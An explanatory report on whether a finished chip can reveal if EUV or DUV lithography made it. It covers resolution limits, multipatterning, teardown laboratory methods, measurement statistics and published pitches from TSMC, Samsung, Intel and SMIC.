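# Can a finished chip reveal which lithography made it?

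## How are a chip's finest patterns printed with EUV and with DUV?

Lithography is the chipmaking step that uses light to lay a pattern on silicon. A machine projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with resist, a film whose chemistry changes where light strikes it. A developer washes part of the resist away, and etching carves the remaining pattern into the material below. The factory then adds new material and repeats the process. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines. Each layer must line up with those beneath it to within nanometres (billionths of a metre), and engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay.

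Two kinds of machine print the smallest patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography shines light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The term DUV also covers some older, coarser machines, but here it means the immersion kind. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and air both absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum.

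Whether EUV or DUV made a given chip has become a political question because China has no open source of EUV machines. ASML is the only company that sells them, and export controls have kept it from selling any to China since 2019, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. Signs of EUV in a Chinese-made chip would therefore point to a machine from an unknown source, either diverted to China or built there. US officials suspect diversion but have published no evidence, and ASML denies it. Shah, Dey and Peverieri mention a Chinese prototype in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*.

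No factory prints a whole chip with EUV. The finest patterns are in the bottom layers: the fins, which are thin silicon ridges that carry current through the transistors, and the lowest layers of wiring, numbered upward as M0, M1 and M2. The wires higher up are wider, so a single DUV exposure or an older machine can print them. Snyder, Light and Niroomand (2021), in *EUV Ecosystem Expansion into DRAM Manufacturing*, counted about three EUV layers in the "7nm+" process of 2019 and more than ten in 5 nm processes. (Names like "7 nm" label a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any particular feature.) DUV still handles most of the layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (2026). An "EUV chip" is thus a chip with some EUV layers, and an analyst has to determine separately for each layer which light printed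 it.

### The finest pitch from one exposure

The usual measure of fineness is pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next: one line width plus one space. The limit on it follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML writes as CD = k1 × λ / NA, where CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature. If lines and spaces are equally wide, the pitch is twice that:

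minimum pitch = 2 × k1 × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, which depends on how wide a cone of light they take in. It reaches 1.35 in the best DUV machines and 0.55 in the newest EUV ones, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, though most EUV production uses machines with an NA of 0.33. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, but the film of water raises DUV above that limit. k1 covers the rest of the process, including the angle of the illumination, the design of the mask and the quality of the resist. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but not below 0.25.

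That floor comes from diffraction. A mask of fine parallel lines splits the light into beams that leave at different angles, and the finer the lines, the wider the angles. The lens must collect at least two of these beams to form an image of the lines. At k1 = 0.25, the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. If the lines are any finer, one beam misses the lens and the image becomes an even grey.

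For DUV, the formula gives a minimum pitch of 2 × 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 71 nm. For EUV with the common 0.33 NA optics, it gives 2 × 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 20 nm. EUV's wavelength is fourteen times shorter, but its pitch is only three and a half times finer because EUV mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light.

Chips in production have looser pitches than these. The table compares the formula's limit with the finest pitch in the machines' specifications, which is twice the stated resolution. The EUV resolutions come from ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, and the DUV resolution comes from *ASML Veldhoven*, a listing of the company's immersion machines in the trade directory Environmental Expert.

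| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit from the formula | Finest specified pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 71 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV, standard optics | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 20 nm | 26 nm |
| EUV, "High NA" optics | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 12 nm | 16 nm |

Other sources give similar limits. ITRS's *Lithography* (2011), a chapter of the chip industry's joint roadmap, put the limit for a single DUV exposure at 80 nm. *High-NA EUVL*, from the Belgian research institute imec, also puts the limit for standard EUV in volume production at about 26 nm. The most common type of resist is likely to produce more defects below 28 nm, according to *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) from IRDS, ITRS's successor. So 76 to 80 nm for DUV and 26 to 28 nm for EUV are reasonable working figures.

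Solving the formula for k1 gives 0.27 for DUV at a pitch of 76 nm and 0.32 for EUV at 26 nm. DUV therefore works close to its physical limit, while EUV stays further above its own. The gap exists because the formula describes only the optical image. The resist has to record that image and the etch has to transfer it into solid material, over a whole wafer and with few failures. imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, from February 2026, shows that metal lines come out coarser than lines in resist. The institute printed lines in resist at 16 nm pitch with a High NA machine in 2024, but the finest metal lines it reported from such a machine in 2025 had a pitch of 18 nm, or 20 nm for the usual kind of wiring, where metal fills trenches.

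The formula also slightly overstates how finely real circuits can be printed, because it applies to regular parallel lines. Holes are harder to print, and the High NA machine that resolved lines at 16 nm pitch resolved holes only at 24 nm.

### Going finer with several exposures

Chipmakers wanted pitches below 76 nm years before EUV was ready for production. They achieved them with multipatterning, which builds one layer from several exposures, or from one exposure and a series of deposition and etching steps. According to ITRS, flash memory makers were already producing chips at 64 nm pitch this way in 2011.

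The simplest method is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Engineers divide the lines of a layer between two masks so that close neighbours never share one. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the second set into the gaps. Two patterns at 80 nm pitch ideally interleave into one at 40 nm. Each mask is roughly a copy of part of the drawn layout, which makes the method easy for designers to follow (Abercrombie 2015, *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*). Its weakness is overlay. If the machine places the second set 2 nm too far left, the gaps alternate between 2 nm too narrow and 2 nm too wide.

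Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) does away with that second placement. It goes like this:

1. The factory prints lines at a pitch that one exposure can manage and etches them into a sacrificial layer. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
2. It deposits a thin film of even thickness over everything, including the mandrels' sidewalls.
3. It etches straight down until the film has gone from the flat surfaces. On the sidewalls the film stands tall, so it survives there. These upright remnants are the spacers.
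4. It removes the mandrels and leaves the spacers standing, two for every printed line.
5. It etches the spacers' pattern into the layer below.

A spacer forms on each side of every mandrel, so the number of lines doubles and the pitch halves. The film's thickness sets the spacers' width, so no lens needs to resolve them. SADP has its own errors. Abercrombie says spacer etching is the hardest thing to control, because etching too far thins the spacers and leaves neighbouring shapes with unequal widths.

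The spacers mark different features on different layers. In the usual process for fins, each spacer marks where a fin will go. In the process for wires that Abercrombie describes, the spacers mark the insulation between wires, and the factory etches trenches beside them and fills the trenches with copper.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the cycle. The process in *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* starts from a DUV immersion print at 90 nm pitch, with 40 nm lines and 50 nm spaces. The factory transfers this print into mandrels, coats them with silicon dioxide, etches the coating back to spacers and strips the mandrels with an oxygen plasma. That halves the pitch to 45 nm. The pattern of the first spacers then serves as the mandrel for a second set, and repeating the deposition, etch and removal reduces the pitch to 22.5 nm.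 A last etch transfers the pattern into the silicon, leaving fins about 7 nm wide at the top. The only light used to form their lines came from a machine that cannot print a pitch below 71 nm.

A spacer runs all the way around its mandrel, so the two lines it forms join at both ends in a closed loop. The method also favours long, regularly spaced lines, while a circuit needs separate pieces of various lengths with empty areas between them. A further exposure therefore has to remove or block the unwanted parts, using a mask called a cut mask or block mask.

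Abercrombie gives the example of two short wires side by side. The designer puts the first on the mandrel mask and makes it longer than needed. The designer also adds a third shape, which isn't part of the circuit, on the far side of the second wire so that a spacer will form there. The block mask then covers everything except the two stretches of trench that the circuit needs. *Self-Aligned Spacer Patterning for Minimum Pitch Metal in DRAM*, by chentfred, describes two ways to make the cuts. The mask can stop the trench from forming at the cut, or the factory can etch a break into a finished metal line.

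Cut masks bring back some of the overlay problem, since each cut has to hit its own line and miss the neighbours. The same resolution formula also applies to cut masks, so cuts that are close together may need more than one mask.

Each extra patterning step adds expense and time and can spoil some chips. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7 nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, against nine with EUV. Snyder and colleagues write that a single EUV layer replaces five DUV masks. Manufacturers therefore have reason to buy an EUV machine, but one that cannot buy it can still reach the same pitches with DUV if it accepts the expense.

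### Two separate questions

The number of exposures does not always distinguish EUV from DUV, because EUV can also need more than one. The hope was roughly that EUV would need one exposure where DUV needed several, and this held for the first EUV layers. But pitches have kept shrinking, and the tightest have reached the limit of what 0.33 NA optics can print in a single exposure. IRDS had already stated that "EUV will not replace multiple patterning" and predicted double patterning with EUV as logic chips shrank further.

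Chipmakers now routinely plan to combine standard EUV with multipatterning. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC will do so for its next two generations, A16 and A14, according to Tom's Hardware. For wiring at 20 nm pitch and below, imec estimates that standard EUV needs three or four masks per layer where a High NA machine needs one. SemiAnalysis describes an Intel wiring process that uses three standard EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps for a single layer, including SADP to get below the single-exposure limit. The mandrels and spacers are the same in principle as in the DUV version, and the only difference is that the first print is finer.

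The lithographer Harry Levinson said in Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* that leading-edge manufacturers still use DUV, at 193 nm and with multipatterning, for some tight-pitch layers.

Whether a layer took one exposure or several is a separate question from whether the light was EUV or DUV. Wires at 40 nm pitch could come from one EUV exposure, or from a DUV print at 80 nm followed by SADP and cuts. Traces of spacers in those wires would be evidence against the single exposure. At 20 nm pitch, such traces would help much less in telling EUV from DUV, because neither DUV nor standard EUV can reach that pitch in one exposure, as Fred Chen pointed out on SemiWiki in 2025. Both SADP on a 40 nm EUV print and SAQP on an 80 nm DUV print produce a 20 nm pitch. Engineers treat these as competing ways to make the same product. *Integrated self-aligned quadruple patterning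 flow for sub-7nm application* (Liu, Thibaut and colleagues, 2019), for example, compares SAQP using DUV with SADP using EUV for lines below 30 nm pitch, on cost, number of steps and line quality.

A factory can use both DUV and EUV on a single layer. It can make the lines with DUV and spacers, then use one EUV exposure to pattern the cuts in them. Cuts are among the places where TSMC brought in EUV to replace several DUV masks, according to Snyder and colleagues.

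## What does a teardown laboratory do, and how exactly can it measure?

By the time a chip goes on sale, the factory has stripped away the resist, the mandrels and usually the spacers. A teardown laboratory has only the finished structures, so its analysts infer the patterning steps from sizes, shapes and materials. They can measure a single wire very exactly, but showing that it is typical of the millions around it is harder, and multipatterning can leave differences of only a nanometre or two between neighbours.

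### From the phone to the bare chip

The laboratory first obtains the product. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes the first public teardown from the research firm SemiAnalysis's new laboratory in Oregon. The chip was the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that the Chinese foundry (contract chipmaker) SMIC makes for Huawei. It sits beneath a stack of memory chips in the same package. An X-ray scan can show such a stack and the outlines of its chips before anyone opens the package.

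Acid then dissolves the plastic and leaves the die, the bare piece of silicon, undamaged. Torrance and James, two engineers at the teardown company Chipworks, write in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* that this is perhaps the only step that has stayed the same for decades.

The die often carries a code that identifies the design and sometimes the company behind it. An earlier Huawei processor was marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, according to *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* by TechInsights, the established commercial laboratory, which is based in Ottawa and is SemiAnalysis's main rival. The code does not show which lithography was used, and a company can print whatever code it likes. To find out which factory made the chip, analysts measure its structures and look for a match in a database of known processes. *CRESS* (2026) includes this step in its outline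 of the workflow.

Analysts often sacrifice one copy of an unfamiliar chip by cutting straight down through all its layers, according to *SoK*, a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026). The cut face shows each layer's materials and thickness, which analysts use to plan how to take a second copy apart from the top. They remove one layer at a time by polishing, wet chemicals or plasma. They must keep the surface flat and stop before they damage the layer below. Torrance and James wrote that a modern laboratory needs over a hundred recipes for this. Uneven removal leaves residue over some wires and eats others away, so an irregularity in the image may come from the laboratory rather than the factory.

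A scanning electron microscope (SEM) then sweeps a beam of electrons across the exposed layer and builds an image from the electrons that come back. This view from above, called plan view, shows the layer's pattern as the designer drew it, including how the wires run, where they end, and where a cut falls between two of them. It also shows how straight the edges are over a long distance, but very little about a wire's depth or the slope of its sides.

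For that reason, Torrance and James say that plan view gives "limited process information" and treat cross-sections as the main source. Their ranking suits questions about how a transistor is built, but plan view probably deserves more weight for questions about patterning, because cut masks leave traces at the ends of wires and a single cross-section will miss most of those ends.

### Slices along and across the fins

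For the finest detail, the laboratory uses a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip. A beam of ions mills out the slice, and the direction of the cut determines which features the analyst can measure. On the Kirin 9030, the M0 and M2 wires run parallel to the fins, while the M1 and M3 wires and the gates, the electrodes that switch the transistors, run at right angles to them. A slice across the fins therefore shows the fins and the M0 and M2 wires end-on, so the analyst can measure their pitch. Measuring M1 requires another slice, cut along the fins.

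A wire's cross-section shows its width, height and the slope of its sides. A repeating difference in width or spacing between neighbouring wires can indicate that the manufacturer used spacers to pattern them, and so suggest how many patterning steps it used.

A slice is thick compared with the features in it. *Beware of Artifacts When Characterizing Nanometer Device Features*, by engineers at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, gives a usual thickness of 50 to 150 nm, while a fin may be 7 nm wide. Everything within that thickness is superimposed in one flat image. If the wires run straight through the slice, the image averages each edge over the thickness, which helps in measuring spacing but hides roughness. If a wire ends or bends inside the slice, its image overlaps with whatever lies behind it, and the analyst may misplace an edge.

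Electron ptychography, a newer technique, recovers the lost depth. The microscope records how the electrons scatter at every position of the beam, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from those patterns. Karapetyan, Zeltmann and colleagues (2025), in *3D Atomic-Scale Metrology of Strain Relaxation and Roughness*, applied it to a slice about 38 nm thick from prototype transistors. An ordinary image showed a patch of hafnium oxide that seemed to intrude into the silicon, which could have been a real defect or damage from cutting the slice. Ptychography placed the patch 10 nm below the slice's surface, so the defect was real. The whole procedure takes about two days, but one preliminary reconstruction covers roughly 20 × 20 × 30 nm, which is too small to hold two neighbouring wires at a 30 nm pitch. The technique is therefore better suited to studying one edge closely than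 to comparing many gaps.

Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS) identifies the materials in a slice. The microscope's electrons knock other electrons out of the atoms, which then give off X-rays at energies specific to each element. In one of SemiAnalysis's slices, rows of three fins and five fins looked like an unusual kind of logic circuit until EDS showed that the cut had hit a block of memory next door. Identifying the materials also helps an analyst work out the order in which the factory deposited and etched its films. It reveals much less about the exposure, since a copper wire has the same composition whichever light printed its trench.

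### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Any length measured in a micrograph depends on the scale of the image. For SEMs, NIST, the US standards institute, has a procedure for calibrating magnification against a reference pattern. TEM users can calibrate against the sample itself, because the atoms in a silicon crystal repeat at a known distance of 0.543 nm. *Realization of SI metre using silicon lattice and Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2019), from BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, explains how.

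Careful measurements can be accurate. *Toward Automated STEM Metrology of Advanced CMOS Devices*, which tested a scanning form of TEM, aimed for an uncertainty below 1%, or about 0.3 nm on a 32 nm pitch. It also describes two problems that can cause a measurement to miss that target: the electron beam can damage insulating material and make features measure larger than they were, and a slice out of line with the crystal gives wrong lengths.

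By simple geometry, a slice that crosses the wires 5° away from the perpendicular makes the pitch look 0.4% too large. At 10° the excess is 1.5%, or half a nanometre on a 32 nm pitch. The thickness of the slice also causes error, and the usual ways to measure it are costly, complicated or not very accurate, according to *A Novel Accurate Thickness Measurement Method Using Specific Structure* (2026).

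A wrong scale or a crooked slice stretches every gap in the image by the same proportion. This error could ruin a comparison between two chips whose pitches differ by half a nanometre, but it hardly affects the comparison that matters for multipatterning, which is between neighbouring gaps in one image.

The choice of where to cut introduces another error that more careful microscopy will not fix. Ahmad and Wagner measured an M2 pitch of about 43 nm on a TSMC chip they used for comparison, although they put the true pitch at about 40 nm. They suspect the wires were sparse at that spot. They also warn that their finest dimensions come from "a handful of cuts" and are approximate.

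### How many gaps are enough?

Random error differs from gap to gap, and averaging reduces it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether every second gap in a row of wires is wider than the others, as happens when a factory misplaces the second exposure in LELE. Say the true difference is 1 nm and each measured gap has a random error of 1 nm (one standard deviation).

The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so for n gaps it is 1/√n nm. The analyst compares two such averages, and their difference has an error of √(2/n) nm. A common rule is to accept a difference only if it is more than twice its error. Chance alone then produces a false difference about one time in twenty.

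| Gaps in each group | Gaps in all | Error of the difference | Chance of establishing the 1 nm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.0 nm | 16% |
| 8 | 16 | 0.5 nm | 50% |
| 18 | 36 | 0.33 nm | 84% |
| 32 | 64 | 0.25 nm | 98% |

Eighteen gaps per group, or 36 in all, is a sensible minimum. With only eight per group, a true difference of 1 nm is exactly twice the error in the measured difference, so random error will push the measurement below the threshold half the time. If the true difference is only 0.5 nm, or the error per gap is 2 nm, the analyst needs four times as many gaps.

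The calculation treats the errors as independent, which holds if the analyst locates both edges of every gap separately. If the analyst instead measures from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next, placing a wire too far right widens the gap on its left and narrows the one on its right. The error shifts the two groups in opposite directions, so the analyst needs about twice as many gaps. An analyst who tries several groupings before finding one that works should also set a stricter threshold.

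At a 32 nm pitch, 36 gaps take up about 1.2 µm. The close-ups that Ahmad and Wagner published are 562.5 nm wide for wiring, enough for 17 gaps, and 321.4 nm wide for fins, enough for ten. The usable number is lower because wide power wires and the spaces between groups of fins interrupt the row. One close-up is therefore too little to establish a 1 nm difference, though four or five might be enough. Even then, the result would hold only for the places where the slices came from, since a factory's errors vary across a die and from wafer to wafer.

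### Imaging a large part of the die

An automated SEM can image a far larger area. It photographs a layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, and software stitches them together. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 IEEE security conference paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the best public test of how useful such images are. It tested whether an inspector could find malicious changes to a chip. One team altered ten logic cells (small standard blocks of circuitry) in the design files for each of four chips. The other team ground and etched each chip from the back to expose the lowest layer, imaged it, and compared every cell with the altered files.

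| Technology | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | about 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | about 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | about 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | about 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The smallest of these areas is about 17 million times the area of chip inside a TEM slice 562.5 nm wide and 100 nm thick, so sampling is no longer the weak point. The errors come from dust and debris, which caused false alarms at 161 cells, and from stitching, which distorted the mosaic so that the team had to correct its perspective. An analyst would do better to measure gaps within single tiles.

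Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They averaged many copies of each type of cell before comparing them, which reduced the noise, as averaging does for gaps in the example above. This time they missed none of the changes, though some cells with different functions still looked the same.

This does not carry over directly to the chips in dispute. Finding a swapped cell is easier than finding a 1 nm shift, and the inspectors had the design files, which a laboratory that buys a phone does not have. A search for alternating gaps doesn't need those files, because it compares parts of the same chip with each other. Scale is a bigger obstacle. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so imaging a single layer would take about seven months at the pace of the 28 nm chip, and longer at the finer resolution it would need.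 Imaging one square millimetre is more realistic, and that area would still contain far more wires than the statistics require. Little research has been published on such chips. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with fins, and noted that software struggles with thin, rough or closely spaced wires.

X-rays can image every layer of a chip without stripping the layers off one by one. In X-ray ptychography, a beam scans the sample in overlapping spots while a detector records the diffraction patterns, and a computer combines patterns from many angles into a three-dimensional image. Tomas Aidukas and colleagues published the record in *Nature* in 2024. Their paper, *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography*, reports imaging a commercial 7 nm-class chip at 4 nm resolution and 14,000 resolution elements per second, 170 times faster than before.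 Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that data collection took 40 hours and that stronger beams could in theory cut this to one.

At that rate, 40 hours yields about two billion elements. If each is a cube 4 nm across, they fill a cube about 5 µm on a side. A dense layer at 32 nm pitch would fit about 150 wires into that width, four times as many as the example needs, and the same image would include the layers above and below. A 1 nm difference might still be detectable at 4 nm resolution, because averaging over many wires can give a more precise measurement than the blur on any one wire allows. Distortions in the reconstruction would have to be smaller than 1 nm.

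The 4 nm work depended on the Swiss Light Source, a synchrotron (a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays). Two later papers dealt with coarser chips. *BeST* (2026) tested a new reconstruction method on a 40 nm-class microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes an instrument that fits in an ordinary laboratory and needs far less time than the roughly 240 hours required with its previous detector, but it targeted 160 nm features. Teardown companies cannot yet do this kind of work on advanced chips in-house.

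### What the laboratories publish and what they sell

The most complete product of a teardown is a process-flow report, a reconstruction of how the factory built the chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* includes the pitch of every wiring layer, the type of lithography for each layer and the complete set of masks. The report on the earlier Huawei processor includes a spreadsheet of hundreds of manufacturing steps.

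A finished chip contains none of the masks used to make it, so the analyst has to infer the mask set. The analyst measures a pitch, decides which patterning method would produce it, and adds the cut masks that the layout seems to require. Dick James, who used to analyse processes at TechInsights, writes that its comparison reports "fill in possible stages that were performed but removed". This is a normal part of the job, and people who know how factories work can do it well. But the spreadsheet entry assigning a layer to DUV or EUV is a conclusion, and a reader needs the images and the reasoning to judge it.

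Detailed measurements are mostly for subscribers. TechInsights publishes its main findings and a short summary, and keeps the measurements on its paid platform. SemiAnalysis published more for free: micrographs with their widths, a list of pitches, and an explanation of how it concluded that particular layers used double or quadruple patterning. Its analysis of materials and process flow is also behind a paywall. University researchers are more open in principle, but Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers they reviewed, and researchers often don't publish real chip images because of legal worries.

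The two companies also differ in what they are willing to conclude. TechInsights lists a lithography type for each layer. Ahmad and Wagner decline to assign any layer of the TSMC chip to EUV, although that process is known to use it. They write that their cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but "not lithography wavelength". TechInsights may have better evidence, since it has examined more chips over a longer period, but readers without a subscription can't check this.

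## What does the pitch of wires and fins prove?

Pitch is among the easiest things to measure on a finished chip, and people often infer EUV from it. They reason that DUV cannot print lines below a certain pitch, so a chip with finer lines must have been made with EUV. *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, from the chip newsletter Angstronomics, assumes something similar when it says that "EUV is needed to shrink the lowest metal layers further". Those layers had a pitch of 40 nm in TSMC's first 7 nm process.

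The measurement is usually good enough, since an error of one or two nanometres rarely matters here. The mistake in the argument is to treat 76 to 80 nm as the DUV limit. That figure applies only to a single exposure, and the limit falls to about 38 nm with SADP and 19 nm with SAQP.

### Published pitches, with and without EUV

Manufacturers have published some pitches themselves. Samsung presented the pitches for its 7 nm process at a 2018 conference covered in WikiChip Fuse's *VLSI 2018*. TSMC did the same for N3E, the more widely used version of its 3 nm process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023). Intel published those for Intel 4 in *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors optimized for High Density* (2022). The online reference WikiChip lists the design rules for TSMC's N7 and also covers Samsung's 5 nm process. Tom's Hardware's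 *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) compares several generations of Intel's processes.

Other figures come from teardowns. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) gives the metal pitch of Intel's 10 nm process. Angstronomics measured a fin pitch of 28 nm on TSMC's N5, using electron microscope images of an Apple A15 processor. It calculated the M0 pitch, also 28 nm, from TSMC's statement that N5's finest metal pitch was 30% smaller than N7's 40 nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+3. They report that N+3's M0 pitch is 19% smaller than N+2's, which implies an N+2 pitch of about 40 nm.

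| Process | Finest metal pitch | EUV for those wires? | Fin pitch | EUV for the fins? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 40 nm | No | 30 nm | No | WikiChip |
| TSMC N6 | about 40 nm | Not disclosed | 34 nm | Not disclosed | Ahmad and Wagner |
| TSMC N5 | 28 nm | Not disclosed | 28 nm | Not disclosed | Angstronomics |
| TSMC N3E | 23 nm | Not disclosed | 26 nm | Not disclosed | WikiChip Fuse |
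| Samsung 7 nm | 36 nm | Yes | 27 nm | No | WikiChip Fuse |
| Samsung 5 nm | 36 nm | Yes | 27 nm | Probably not | WikiChip |
| Intel 10 nm | 36 nm | No | 34 nm | No | TechInsights, Tom's Hardware |
| Intel 4 | 30 nm | Probably not | 30 nm | Not disclosed | *Intel 4 CMOS Technology* |
| Intel 18A | 32 nm (36 nm in Panther Lake) | Yes | No fins | – | Tom's Hardware, Ahmad and Wagner |
| SMIC N+2 | about 40 nm | None known | Not given | None known | Ahmad and Wagner |
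| SMIC N+3 | 32.5 nm | None known | 30–32 nm | None known | Ahmad and Wagner |

"Not disclosed" means the process uses EUV somewhere, but the manufacturer has not said whether it uses it for that feature. Intel's 18A has no fins because its transistors use stacked horizontal ribbons of silicon.

Sources disagree about N7's fin pitch. WikiChip gives 30 nm, while Ahmad and Wagner say the usual figure is 33 nm. They measured 34 nm on N6, which is supposed to keep N7's pitches. The measurement is probably more reliable, but the argument holds either way, because DUV can reach both 30 and 34 nm with SAQP but not with SADP.

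Two pairs of processes in the table are evidence against inferring EUV from pitch. Intel's 10 nm process and Samsung's 7 nm process both have a finest metal pitch of 36 nm, but Intel made its wires with DUV and Samsung used a single EUV exposure. TSMC's N7 and N6 both have a 40 nm metal pitch. N7 uses no EUV, while MDWiki's *7 nm process* records that TSMC expected to use it on up to five layers of N6. A factory with a few undeclared EUV tools could similarly use them to save masks on an existing process without changing any pitch.

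Samsung's 7 nm process also shows that the finest lines on an EUV chip are not necessarily made with EUV. Samsung used DUV and SAQP to make the fins, at 27 nm pitch, and EUV to make the coarser wires above them.

### Where both methods work

The smallest pitch one exposure can print is about 76 nm for DUV and 26 nm for standard EUV. Halving or quartering these limits shows which methods can make a regular row of lines at a given pitch.

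| Pitch | With DUV | With standard EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Above 76 nm | One exposure | One exposure |
| 38–76 nm | SADP or LELE | One exposure |
| 26–38 nm | SAQP, or three or more interleaved exposures | One exposure |
| 19–26 nm | SAQP | SADP or LELE |
| 13–19 nm | More steps than SAQP | SADP or LELE |

Either kind of light can therefore produce any pitch from about 19 nm to 76 nm, and every metal and fin pitch in the first table falls within that range. A factory could still use EUV above 76 nm, but it would have little reason to.

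The costs differ a great deal within the range. James looked at a TSMC comparison for a routing layer of N5, in which one EUV mask replaced five DUV masks. Assuming a pitch of about 30 nm, he worked out that DUV would need SAQP or three interleaved exposures, plus a couple of cut masks. So a 30 nm pitch is decent evidence of EUV in a chip from TSMC, which can buy either machine, but much weaker evidence in a chip from SMIC, which cannot buy EUV machines.

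TSMC's N3E comes closest to the bottom of the range, with a wire pitch of 23 nm. That is finer than standard EUV can comfortably print in one exposure, and James writes in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that the 3 nm generation needs multipatterned EUV. N3E went back to a single exposure on some layers to reduce cost. WikiChip Fuse estimates that N3E has 19 EUV layers, compared with 25 in N3B, the original version.

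None of these shipped logic chips has a pitch below 19 nm. The 2 nm generation probably doesn't either, since Gizmochina's *Huawei pushes toward 2 nm chips without EUV* (2025) equates a 21 nm metal pitch with the 2 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Imec has reported 18 nm metal lines, but these were research results.

Even a pitch below 19 nm would not quite prove which lithography made the chip. A third round of spacers could in principle halve the pitch again, to about 9.5 nm. Each round adds errors in film thickness and etching, so a factory might never get enough working chips this way, but that is a judgement about engineering and cost, and the wavelength itself does not rule the method out. Electron beams can also draw very fine lines, though far too slowly for mass production.

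### SMIC's wires are finer than Intel's

Ahmad and Wagner's teardown found a finer M0 wire pitch in a chip from SMIC, which has no EUV machines, than in one from Intel, which has them. The pitch is 32.5 nm in Huawei's Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's N+3 process, and 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processor, made on 18A.

Intel chose the wider spacing. In most chips, the wires that deliver power share the front of the chip with the signal wires. Intel's 18A moves power delivery to the back, which gives the signal wires more room. Intel (2026) says in its technology brief that this arrangement "avoids aggressive frontside metal pitch scaling". Backside power and direct EUV printing together remove up to 44% of the masks and 42% of the process steps at two of the lowest signal layers. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel prints each layer from M0 to M2 with a single EUV pass. The process allows an M0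 pitch of 32 nm, but Panther Lake's is 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference to the chip's heavy use of high-performance cells, which are larger and faster.

Intel's own processes support the same conclusion. Intel 4 had an M0 pitch of 30 nm, and James reports that Intel patterned that layer with SAQP. For the later 18A process, Intel switched the layer to a single EUV exposure and loosened the minimum pitch to 32 nm.

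If the question is whether SMIC has a hidden EUV machine, its N+3 wires can't serve as proof that DUV reaches 32.5 nm, because that argument assumes SMIC printed them with DUV. Nobody outside the company has watched it print them. Analysts believe it used DUV because China has no known supply of EUV machines and because the measured line widths are consistent with SAQP.

Intel 4 is better evidence for wires. SAQP at a 30 nm pitch starts from a print at 120 nm, which DUV can easily make in one exposure, so a factory would gain nothing by using EUV for that step. Intel did use EUV elsewhere in the process. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* notes that the company combined EUV and SAQP at the tightest pitches without saying exactly which layers used which, so it is still an inference, though a strong one, that Intel printed M0 with DUV. The evidence for fins is more direct,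 since Samsung stated that it made its 27 nm fins with DUV.

The comparison is also not a valid ranking of the two companies, though headlines used it as one. M0 only connects points within a cell. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* says that 18A packs transistors more densely and is far more energy-efficient.

### Finer DUV pitches on paper

Chinese companies have described ways to reach pitches well below 32.5 nm with DUV. Huawei filed a patent application in 2022 for a form of SAQP that would produce a 21 nm metal pitch with four DUV exposures, according to Gizmochina. The lithography researcher Frederick Chen drew attention to the application after its publication in 2025. Notebookcheck reported that the patent office had not yet approved it at that point. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* describes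 earlier quadruple-patterning patents from Huawei and from SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment maker that works with Huawei.

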